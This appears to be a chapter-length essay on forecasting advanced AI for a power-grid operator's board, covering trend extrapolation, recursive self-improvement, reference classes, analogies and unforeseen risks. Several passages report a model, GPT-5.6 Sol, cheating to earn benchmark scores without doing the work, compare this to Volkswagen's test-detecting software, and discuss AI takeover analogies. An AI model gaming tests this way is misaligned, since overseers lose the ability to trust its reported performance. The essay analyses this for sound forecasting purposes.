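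Questions about benchmarks resolve quickly, but questions about human-level AI may stay open for decades. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because nobody can check how often events given a 30 per cent chance happen until enough of those forecasts have resolved. They also report that long-range forecasts are unstable. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey one year before. The same survey's median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Framing a question differently can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, even if the definition stays the same.

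The evidence suggests that people who relied on judgement underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, while, by Naam's figures, people who extrapolated those scores expected too much of AI at work. A board that corrected for the first error by moving every forecast earlier would make the second one worse. The base rate for technologies in general might help, but the board would first have to decide which technologies to count.

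### Extending the trend to self-improvement

The most consequential extrapolation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same faster. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad objects that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. One of his examples is Moore's Law, where economists have estimated that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that the slowest part of a process can hold up the rest, that physical limits eventually constrain progress, and that enormous growth in computing power has often produced much smaller gains in performance.

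Suppose each doubling of AI capability makes research *s* times as fast, while the next doubling needs *k* times as much research. In this simple model, each doubling takes *k*/*s* times as long as the one before, so the dispute depends on whether *k* is larger or smaller than *s*. If the first doubling takes 12 months, *s* is 2 and *k* is 3, the next two take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows. If *k* is 1.5 instead, they take 9 months and just under 7. The model then predicts infinitely many doublings within 48 months, so some limit must eventually slow progress, but capability could grow a great deal first.

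Defenders of the hypothesis can reply with Thorstad's own figure. Chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each doubling needed about 15 per cent more researchers than the last, which makes *k* about 1.15. If AI software were similar, even a modest gain in research speed would be enough for acceleration. But *s* must still be larger than *k*, and Thorstad's point about modest gains in performance is a reason to doubt that it is. Nobody knows whether ideas for AI software become scarce at the same rate as ideas for chips, either.

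Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The Indian Express reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports an overall range from METR of 1.3 to 3 times and a best guess that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

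This directly challenges Thorstad, but the published evidence is limited. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much", as well as METR's Ajeya Cotra, who believes that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Cotra also asks for much more concrete evidence. Her "naively" is an important qualification, because a faster rate over one year doesn't establish that the rate will keep rising.

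The case also resembles Goodman's riddle. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could defend two accounts of the past year. Either progress had jumped once with Claude Mythos and then continued at its old rate, or it had sped up for good. Scores from Anthropic's unreleased models ruled out the single jump, but they can't rule out a speed-up that ends next year. Zvi also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

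Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, yet progress was only about twice as fast. Unreliable self-reports could explain the gap, but so could bottlenecks. If AI made half the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go about 1.8 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.5/12)), and even an infinitely fast AI would only double the overall speed. In that case, further acceleration depends on whether AI takes over the remaining half.

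METR tried a different measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on labour for each 1 per cent improvement, and gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. They started from a version that volunteers had already improved dozens of times, so few easy gains were left, and newer models may do better. Still, this was real AI research, and the gains were much smaller than one might expect from a time horizon of many hours.

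### From a score to a capability to a goal

If METR's chart reaches 400 hours in a few years, as an earlier extrapolation predicted, the board might conclude that the score will rise further, that an agent with this score could run the board's network, and that the agent would run it well. The trend supports only the first of these conclusions.

The trend justifies expecting longer time horizons only over the next year or so, on tasks like METR's, and only if investment and training methods continue roughly as they are. The forecast's range should be at least as wide as the one between 19 and 93 hours. No comparable evidence supports an estimate for the twelfth year.

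Whether a 400-hour agent could restore power after a storm depends on how similar restoration is to the tasks METR scores. A computer can check whether an agent has found the fault in a recorded breakdown, and reinforcement learning has driven rapid gains on such problems. Deciding whether to risk a weakened line to reconnect a village sooner may have no agreed answer. METR's November tests included less definite work of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Those results describe current models, and later ones may improve. The operator would learn more by giving the agent records of 100 storms on the operator's own network and having engineers judge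 the agent's plans.

Even a very long time horizon doesn't show what an agent will want, because agents with different goals can earn the same score, as with the robot trained to find a red square. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is some evidence about its goals, since it suggests that the model's choices sometimes favoured a higher score over doing the work. But METR could learn this only by examining how the model had succeeded. Someone who saw only the 270-hour point on the chart would have mistaken the cheating for skill.

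## Choosing what to compare an unprecedented agent with

Extrapolating a trend requires a series of past measurements, and the board has none for an event that has never happened, such as the arrival of an AI system that can do any intellectual job as well as a person. But it can look for similar past events and check how often, or how soon, they happened. Forecasters call this set of events a reference class, and the frequency they calculate from it a base rate.

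The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used to tell a story about a team he belonged to, which was writing a school textbook and expected to finish in about two years. One member, an expert on curricula, had made much the same estimate as the others. When Kahneman asked him how similar teams had done, he recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had all taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. In 1993 Kahneman and Dan Lovallo used the term "inside view" for forecasting from the details of one's own plan, as the team had done. They used "outside view" for ignoring most of those details and relying on the statistics of similar cases.

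### One case, many classes

Textbook teams are an obvious class, but most things belong to several classes, which can give different estimates. Suppose the operator has 1,000 circuit breakers of one make, and ten jam in a year. Of the 100 near the coast, where salt corrodes them, five jam. Of the 200 that engineers have recently serviced, one does. A recently serviced breaker on the coast then has a 1, 5 or 0.5 per cent chance of jamming in a year, depending on which class the operator uses. The class that matches it most closely, breakers that are both coastal and recently serviced, has only eight members. None of them has jammed, but eight are too few to show that none will.

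Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide a decision, although many regard it as a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency. Someone who says that a probability is just her own degree of belief can escape it, but then she can't explain why anyone should act on the number. Hájek's partial solution is to treat all probabilities as conditional. On this view, a breaker has a 5 per cent chance of jamming given that it is on the coast, but it has no unconditional chance of jamming. He concedes that the operator still has to choose a condition before deciding whether to replace the breaker.

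The operator can at least check its choices, because it makes 1,000 predictions a year. If coastal breakers jam more often than it predicted, it can correct the forecast for all of them. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem in this way when people make many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. The first arrival of human-level AI is an individual case, so forecasters can't check their choice of comparison the way the operator can.

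### A base rate for something that has never happened

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to get a probability from a record, even one that contains no successes. For a yearly record, his reasoning goes like this:

1. Assume that the event has the same unknown chance *p* of happening each year, whatever happened in earlier years.
2. Before looking at the record, treat every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
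3. The probability of *n* years without the event is then the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over all values of *p*, which is 1/(*n* + 1).
4. For *n* + *m* years without it, the probability is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1).
5. Dividing the second by the first, the chance that *m* more years pass without the event, after *n* have already done so, is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).
6. The chance of a first success within those *m* years is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

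Researchers founded AI as a field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If we count from then, seventy years without human-level AI give a chance of 10/81, or about 12 per cent, that it will arrive within the next ten years. In 2012 a program called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and many researchers turned to the large neural networks behind today's systems. If we count from 2012 instead, fourteen years without human-level AI give a chance of 10/25, or 40 per cent.

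Choosing either date means making an assumption about which years of research are relevant. A board member who starts in 1956 assumes that a year of work on the computers of the 1950s is as informative as a year of work in 2025. One who starts in 2012 assumes that earlier failures are irrelevant because only the present approach matters, and much of the disagreement is about whether that is true. Other dates are just as easy to defend. Starting from Ada Lovelace's notes on Charles Babbage's computing engine in 1843 gives 5 per cent, and starting from 2017, when Google researchers introduced the design behind modern language models, gives 50 per cent.

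The estimate also depends on the unit chosen. The rule assumes the same chance every year, but far more people now work on AI, with far more money and computing power. If the board counts research effort instead of years, and expects the next ten years to contain as much of it as the past seventy, those ten years count as 70 trials. Even the 1956 starting date then gives 70/141, or about 50 per cent.

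Step 2 is the strangest assumption. In 1956, with no failures recorded, the rule would have given human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. A more cautious version replaces the 1 in the denominator with a larger number. With 299, the chance in the first year is 1 in 300, and the two starting dates give 2.6 and 3.1 per cent instead of 12 and 40. The starting date now hardly matters, but only because the answer depends almost entirely on the 1 in 300, for which there is no record. I would not base a fifteen-year contract on any of these figures. The rule does show that seventy years of failure, by themselves, are poor grounds for ruling out success in the next ten.

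### Hanson and Yudkowsky on past transitions

The economist Robin Hanson chose a class of much larger events. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a blog post from June 2008, he wrote that growth had been steady for long periods, with rare jumps to a much faster rate. He counted perhaps four jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. Another post, *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008), quotes an article in which Hanson estimated that each new era had grown between 60 and 250 times as fast as the one before. He concluded that we were perhaps overdue for another jump, that it would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to month. (If the economy now doubles about every 15 years, his multipliers actually give three weeks to three months.)

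The class is very small, since four jumps give only three gaps. The gaps lasted roughly 600 million, 2 million and 10,000 years, so the second and third were each 200 to 300 times shorter than the one before. If the next gap had shrunk as much, the jump after industry would have come in the middle of the nineteenth century. A supporter could call that jump "overdue", as Hanson did, but a critic could call its absence a failed prediction.

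The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already rejected this kind of argument in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), a mailing-list message to Hanson. He claimed that an outside view needs cases that are nearly independent and identically distributed, like repeated rolls of the same die. Teams writing textbooks come fairly close to this, but the evolution of brains and the spread of steam engines do not. He added that people tend to pick an analogy after deciding what it should prove.

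Hanson also used his reference class to predict who would gain. Early adopters of farming and industry had gained less over their rivals than the first humans had over other animals, so he expected the next jump to bring only moderate inequality, and did not expect an AI in a basement to take over the world. He suggested that people had become better at copying an insight without being displaced by whoever had it first, and that trading partners now shared in a winner's gains. Britain, for example, started the industrial revolution but did not pull far ahead of the rest of Western Europe. He also thought it mattered that fewer generations now pass during each doubling of the economy, though he admitted that this depends on generations staying the same length. A program that can copy itself in minutes would reverse the trend. A reader added that farming methods are easy to copy, whereas a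 company can keep an AI system's code on its own server.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects posts from late 2008 in which the two men argued about this. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed using computers in this way in 1962. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up without displacing anyone. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

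Yudkowsky thought that farming "sets too low a standard". He gave most weight to factors such as how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself. He thought these factors explained why human brains had taken over while Engelbart had failed. Both sides could explain Engelbart's case, so it didn't settle the argument.

Yudkowsky later called such exchanges "reference class tennis". *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes a critic who classed the singularity, a sudden and enormous growth in machine intelligence, with beliefs in a coming new world. The critic said those beliefs had come true 0 per cent of the time. Hanson's class implied that another transition was overdue. Such an exchange can go on for ever, because neither class comes with a reason to prefer it. Yudkowsky proposed a "weak inside view" instead, in which people study the causes at work, look only for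 the most extreme changes and describe the consequences without exact figures. One reader asked whether there was any evidence that this beat guessing. Hanson commented that the inside and outside views form a continuum, and that the important question is how well grounded an argument's abstractions are.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, complained in 2021 that people had come to use "outside view" for several different methods: comparing with a reference class, extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several rough models, and dismissing a claim because it sounded weird. Kahneman's textbook story supports only comparison with a reference class. Calling a hunch about weirdness an outside view therefore gives it undeserved credibility. Kokotajlo recommended dropping the phrase and naming the specific method instead.

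### What an analogy needs

An analogy can work from a single past case, so it has to make up in explanation what it lacks in numbers. The philosopher Mary Hesse studied how scientists do this in the 1960s, and Paul Bartha developed the theory further in his 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning*. Between them they suggest a test with three parts:

1. The person making the argument states a causal relation in the source, the case we already understand.
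2. The target, the case we want to know about, resembles the source in the features that the relation depends on.
3. No known difference between the two would break the relation.

One of Hesse's examples compares sound with light. Sound echoes and light reflects, so physicists reasoned that light might also be a wave. That conclusion held up, because waves in general reflect, spread and interfere. But many nineteenth-century physicists used the same comparison to argue that light must travel through some invisible substance, as sound travels through air, and experiments failed to find one. Even an analogy that passes the test only makes its conclusion plausible enough to investigate.

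Many popular comparisons fail at the first part because nobody has stated a relation. For instance, fruit fly populations can double in days, which Epoch AI accepts as proof that physical things can double very fast. But this is weak evidence about industries run by AI, because flies multiply by eating food that is already there, while a factory that builds factories needs mines, power stations and parts.

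Humans displaced other apes, and farmers displaced hunters, because the newcomers wanted the same land and food and were better at getting them. The idea that AI will displace people in the same way therefore depends on future AI systems wanting resources that people also need and being able to take them. A capability gap alone isn't enough, since rats and pigeons have done very well alongside people. Nor was it enough in the Spanish conquest of the Aztec capital, which people often use as an example. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, but when the city fell in 1521 he had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox had already killed much of its population. An AI system might find allies too, but anyone who uses the conquest as a precedent has to argue for that separately.

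The main difference is that people build AI systems and choose how to train them, whereas Conitzer's ants had no such influence over humans. The comparison fails if developers can reliably produce the goals they intend, and mostly holds if they can't. How strong people find the analogy therefore depends on whether they already trust training, so it can't settle a disagreement about whether they should.

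Corporations are a less dramatic comparison. They take in information and choose actions by their likely effects, and some can do things no individual can, such as designing and building an airliner. People have lived with them for centuries. Laws, audits and courts control a company largely through the people in it, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or go to prison. An AI agent contains no such people, so we can't infer from corporations that the same controls would work on it. The operator could restore some of that control by making engineers approve the agent's commands.

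The same comparison better supports a pessimist. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars, about 11 million worldwide, with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. The company gained by passing the test, and the test was easy to distinguish from ordinary driving. An AI agent rewarded for its scores in training may face a similar situation. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, sometimes earned its score without doing the work. Volkswagen's engineers knew they were cheating, and an agent may not, but the comparison needs only the reward and a test that differs from real use.

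### The dispute over AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and other earlier general-purpose technologies, which people can use in almost every part of the economy. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They expect its effects to be profound but to take decades, because someone has to turn each new method into products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work.

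Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits barely showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners found that electrification alone saved them little. The large gains came when they rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see signs of the same delay in AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

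They expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more complex program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One sign it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

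*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superhuman. It argues that they looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest will set the pace of adoption. A hospital that bought a sepsis program had to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff. A doctor with a question can simply open a chatbot, and the reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also says that the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its own systems for research without having to rearrange a factory.

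The two sides use different examples of learning to drive. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand each round of testing. The AI Futures Project answers that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. It therefore attributes the delay to how much data the software needed, and says later software may need less. This is a fair point about the limits of learning, but it leaves out the sixteen years the teenager has already spent learning to see, move and predict what other people will do.

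Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the reply mostly talked past them. They were making a causal claim rather than classifying technologies as normal or abnormal. They argued that many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems and won't disappear when those systems improve their own design, so recursive self-improvement, which the AI Futures Project regards as the central disagreement, matters much less to them. A 2026 essay, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, repeats some of the reply's objections with another year's evidence.

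Hesse's and Bartha's test helps to locate the disagreement. Both sides could accept that electricity spread slowly because factories had to change, but they differ on whether AI can make some of the changes itself. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it, while an AI agent might plan the new layout, write the training manual and fill in the permit application. The agent would still have to wait for construction, and it couldn't make a regulator trust it. The analogy therefore holds better for delays caused by construction, experiments or permission than for those caused by planning and paperwork.

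For the grid operator, I think the comparison supports only the conclusion that its engineers and regulators will probably be slow to let an agent give switching commands, even if a capable one is already on sale. It gives the board little information about how fast AI companies will improve their systems, and no reason to worry less about hackers, who don't need a regulator's permission to use an agent against the network.

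The groups also disagree about what to do when no reference class fits. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI risk has no useful reference class and no precise model, so estimates of it are personal judgements that vary wildly. The AI Futures Project replies that the same is true of nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard as speculative. A quarter of forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 per cent or more. The Project also cites an article from early March 2020 in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. The "growthers", who turned out to be right, extrapolated the curve of infections, while the "base-raters" relied on the fact that the world usually changes slowly.

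The AI Futures Project acknowledges that many alarms have come to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. It answers that great uncertainty doesn't justify acting as if we were certain of safety. I agree, but given those false alarms, the coronavirus story can't show that growthers are usually right. To show that, someone would have to collect many early alarms, including the forgotten ones, and count how many proved correct.

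### Using several comparisons honestly

The board could average its comparisons, but the average depends on the weights. Its comparisons put the chance of human-level AI within ten years at 3, 12 and 40 per cent. A member who gives 80 per cent of the weight to the lowest figure and splits the rest equally gets about 8 per cent, while one who gives 80 per cent to the highest gets about 34. Both can say that they considered every view. Kokotajlo similarly criticised people who collect a handful of loose comparisons and weight them by intuition, because the forecasting-tournament research they cite doesn't recommend this. The board would learn more by keeping the three figures separate and asking whether its choice about the contract differs between 3 and 40 per cent.

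The members can also make it harder to choose a comparison because it gives the answer they want. Before anyone does the arithmetic, they could write down the exact question and the classes they plan to use, and a member who expects the opposite answer could add a class. They could then test each comparison by applying it at an earlier date. Laplace's rule with equal chances, for example, does badly when applied in 1956. They could also check the forecaster's own record separately for each kind of question. Narayanan and Kapoor say that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI technology for the years up to 2026 were "eerily accurate", but that his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed the wrong way, as he has acknowledged. That is a reason to trust him more about what an agent will be able to do than about how quickly grid operators will adopt it.

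The board doesn't have to choose a single comparison for the whole contract. It can use electricity to estimate how long its engineers will take to reorganise the control room, and Volkswagen to write the acceptance test. The test should then include some simulated storms that look exactly like ordinary operation, on dates that neither the supplier nor its agent knows in advance.

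## Leaving room for possibilities nobody has imagined

An acceptance test can include only the storms that somebody thought to simulate. Similarly, the operator's risk register, which lists what might go wrong under the contract, can include only the risks that somebody thought of. Such lists usually end with a line for "other", and whoever fills it in has to judge how much the list leaves out. Psychologists have tested how well people make this judgment.

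### Causes missing from a list

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied a kind of diagram that engineers use to work out how a complex system might fail. A fault tree sorts the possible causes into branches. The tree in the experiment showed why a car might not start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus one for all other problems. The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and to estimate how many of the delays each branch had caused.

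One group of students saw the whole tree, and two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. The researchers told everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. Students who noticed the gaps would have counted the missing causes under "other", so its share should have risen by as much as the missing branches had received on the full tree. The same researchers report the averages, along with results for professional mechanics, in a later chapter in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

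| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share "other" should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Most of the missing share went to the causes people could still see. When the starting, ignition and mischief branches were removed, the students' figure for the battery rose from 26 to 43 per cent. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, almost as insensitive as the students. That is a little harsh, since the mechanics gave "other" about half of what they should have, while the students who saw the same tree gave it less than a third. However, the groups of mechanics were small. In a second experiment,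 people who saw a pruned tree also thought cars were less likely to fail to start.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may be unable to think of the missing causes. They may read the remaining categories too broadly, for instance by counting a faulty starter motor as a battery problem. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The third explanation should worry the grid operator's board if the supplier writes the risk register, because board members may assume that an expert considered any missing risk and ruled it out.

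### Why "other" resists a number

Philosophers call the "other" line a catch-all, the hypothesis that something not on the list will happen. People can sometimes estimate its probability from past failures. Slovic and colleagues report that about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills. If the causes that engineers can list for a new dam add up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, the record suggests that causes missing from their list add about 2.3 in 1,000. The engineers could argue that their dam is safer than average, but they would have to explain why. The board has no such record for agents that nobody has built.

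The catch-all also makes it hard to update on new evidence, because Bayes' rule requires people to say how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis. In 1910 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning about 43 seconds of arc a century faster than Newton's theory implied. They could work out how a hidden planet would affect the orbit, and so how well that hypothesis fitted, but they couldn't say how probable 43 seconds would be under "some theory nobody has thought of". Nobody could do that calculation until Einstein supplied the theory in 1915.

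Putting a value on the catch-all is just as hard. Suppose the board keeps its probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent for shorter, unchanged and longer outages, and that shorter outages would be worth £10 million and longer ones would cost £20 million. Letting the agents give commands then has an expected value of £4 million. If the board sets aside 5 per cent for the catch-all and scales the rest down, the expected value is £3.8 million plus 5 per cent of the average value of a surprise. The plan is worth adopting unless that average is a loss of more than £76 million. The board can't calculate the average, because nobody has described the events it covers.

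### When someone thinks of a new possibility

Someone may eventually add a possibility to the list, and some probability must then move to it from the others. Suppose that after an unexplained outage, engineers assign a probability of 0.6 to faulty hardware and 0.4 to an error by the agent. One of them then suggests that an intruder could have sent the commands.

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, which they called reverse Bayesianism. The old possibilities keep their ratio:

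P(A)/P(B) = P⁺(A)/P⁺(B),

where P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it. If the intruder receives 0.2, the other two share the remaining 0.8 in the old proportion, so 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.48 and 0.32. The rule seems sensible because the thought of an intruder gives the engineers no reason to favour hardware over the agent or the reverse. If they later rule the intruder out, they return to 0.6 and 0.4.

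The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. If it gets 0.01, the two old probabilities become 0.594 and 0.396, and if it gets 0.5, they become 0.3 and 0.2. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds a further assumption to narrow the range of permissible values.

Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that rationality does not always require people to keep the old ratios of probabilities. In one of their counterexamples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are probably having an affair and are not just good friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for him. Because good friends plan surprise parties, he should now think friendship more likely relative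 to an affair than he did before.

Their other counterexample divides the old possibilities more finely without adding a new rival. A filmgoer knows that tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy, and that it is in French or German. She then realises that she might not follow it if the language is difficult. The cinema's owner has simple tastes, so she expects easy language, which she associates with thrillers. Suppose she had thought the two genres equally likely. If she now gives easy language a probability of 0.8, and believes that 70 per cent of films in easy language and 30 per cent of the others are thrillers, her probability for a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, which changes the ratio between the old possibilities.

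She had no reason to connect the owner's tastes with the genre until she thought about difficulty. This counts against a defender who replies that she just remembered something about the owner, and that ordinary learning explains the change. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that when awareness grows, people can't cleanly separate the beliefs it affects from those it doesn't.

Anna Mahtani found a further difficulty in 2021. A guest in a flat hears someone singing in the shower, and thinks it equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, the only tenant she knows of. She then realizes there may be a second tenant, and gives a probability of 0.2 to that person being the singer. If she still thinks Bob and the landlord are equally likely, each gets 0.4. But the probability that the singer is a tenant is then 0.6, which is 1.5 times the landlord's, when before the two were equal. She can't keep both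 ratios the same, because she had treated "Bob" and "a tenant" as the same possibility until she thought of a second tenant.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds by dividing the task into two stages. People first work out how the new possibility relates to what they already believed, then assign probabilities. The engineers could do the same. An intruder is separate from both of their original explanations, so they have no obvious reason to change the relative probabilities of those two. But if someone suggests that a broken sensor fed the agent false readings, the new possibility is a kind of hardware fault, so the hardware explanation should become more probable relative to the agent explanation.

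Economists have also relaxed the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out something that people had thought possible. Schipper (2025) considers a person who slightly doubts her probabilities and keeps other sets in reserve. Suppose she is 51 per cent confident in probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two possibilities, and 49 per cent confident in 0.3 and 0.7. A discovery that shifts her confidence slightly can make her switch to the second set. An observer would see her abandon the old ratio, even though she had applied reverse Bayesianism to each set and to her confidence in them.

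### Surprises over decades

Steele and Stefánsson use solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, as an example of a choice where people can expect their list of possibilities to grow. Even its proponents admit that science can't yet predict the consequences of using it globally, and the history of other radical technologies suggests that some of those consequences haven't occurred to anyone.

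Unlisted possibilities matter more the longer a decision lasts. If something relevant and unlisted has a 5 per cent chance of turning up each year, the chance of this happening at least once is 54 per cent over the operator's fifteen-year contract and more than 99 per cent over a century. A planner can assume that good and bad surprises will cancel out, and so ignore them, only if surprises affect every option equally. In the prickly pear case, releasing a foreign moth left more room for surprises than uprooting the cactus by hand would have done. Letting an agent give switching commands may likewise leave more room for surprises than letting it make recommendations, although a ban on agents could also go wrong in ways that nobody has listed.

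Steele and Stefánsson defend a principle they call Awareness Reflection, under which a person's present probabilities should match the average of those she expects to have once her awareness has grown. They argue that someone who violates it could accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. Suppose the board now gives a 10 per cent chance that a hospital will lose power during the contract. It also thinks its estimate is equally likely to be 10 or 30 per cent after five years of working with agents and meeting problems nobody foresees today. Under the principle, it should raise its estimate to 20 per cent now. The board can do this without describing any of the problems, because it already knows what it means for a hospital to lose power. It cannot apply the principle to harms it has no words for, because it has no expected future estimates of them to average.

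### Counting the ideas that came up once

The board can also check whether the people it consults are running out of ideas. Suppose it asks engineers, hackers and suppliers how an agent might cause harm, and collects 200 proposals, 30 of which describe a pathway that no other proposal describes. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, then gives a chance of 30/200, or 15 per cent, that the next proposal will describe a new pathway.

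Of the 200 proposals, 30 describe a pathway that no other proposal describes. If a proposal chosen at random had arrived last, it would therefore have had a 15 per cent chance of being new. The next proposal should have about the same chance if it comes from the same kind of source, so the board can expect about three new pathways among the next 20 proposals. If the figure later falls to 1 per cent, the board would learn more by asking a different group of people.

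Biologists use the same method to estimate how many of the insects entering a trap will belong to species they haven't yet caught there. But the board's survey collects ideas about accidents rather than actual accidents, so the 15 per cent estimates how many future proposals will be new, not how many future accidents will be. Forty people may name a vivid disaster that never happens, and none of them may have thought of the accident that does. If everyone learned from the same textbook and repeated the same ten pathways, no pathway would appear only once and the estimate would be zero, however much the textbook had left out. The estimate also depends on how the board sorts the proposals, because treating every kind of cyberattack as a separate pathway produces more pathways that appear only once, which raises the estimate.

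The method does sample real events when it is applied to the operator's own records. If 30 of the operator's last 200 outages each had a cause that appears only once in the records, about 15 per cent of the next outages should have a cause that isn't in the records. This gives the catch-all a defensible probability for the present network, which is run by human crews. But the operator has no outages caused by the agents of the twelfth year to count.

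### Storytellers and underwriters

*Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and colleagues, builds on the methods of insurers, who have to estimate the cost of a catastrophe before it happens. Its model sorts catastrophes into three categories: observed, imagined, and known to God alone. Someone may imagine an unknown event, and an imagined event may then happen, but events never move back because the model assumes that nobody forgets them. The aim is to imagine unknown events before they happen. People otherwise tend to assume that nothing worse than the worst past event can happen. Slovic and colleagues describe the same habit among people on flood plains, who seemed to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses they had to worry about.

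The Atlanta car-bomb exercise is a partial example of the method. A government programme wrote the story, and insurers estimated only the losses. Carpenter and colleagues want to repeat the exercise regularly with catastrophes involving AI, and to have underwriters estimate the probability as well as the losses. One team would write each story, and a separate community of underwriters would make the estimates. An agency would then publish the story with the figures and begin another round.

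In the model, catastrophes of a given kind arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and cost ξ on average. The expected loss is therefore λξ a year. An analyst who doesn't speculate will still hear about some imagined catastrophes, and π is the share that she takes into account. Compared with the speculative estimate, her error is

(π − 1)λξ.

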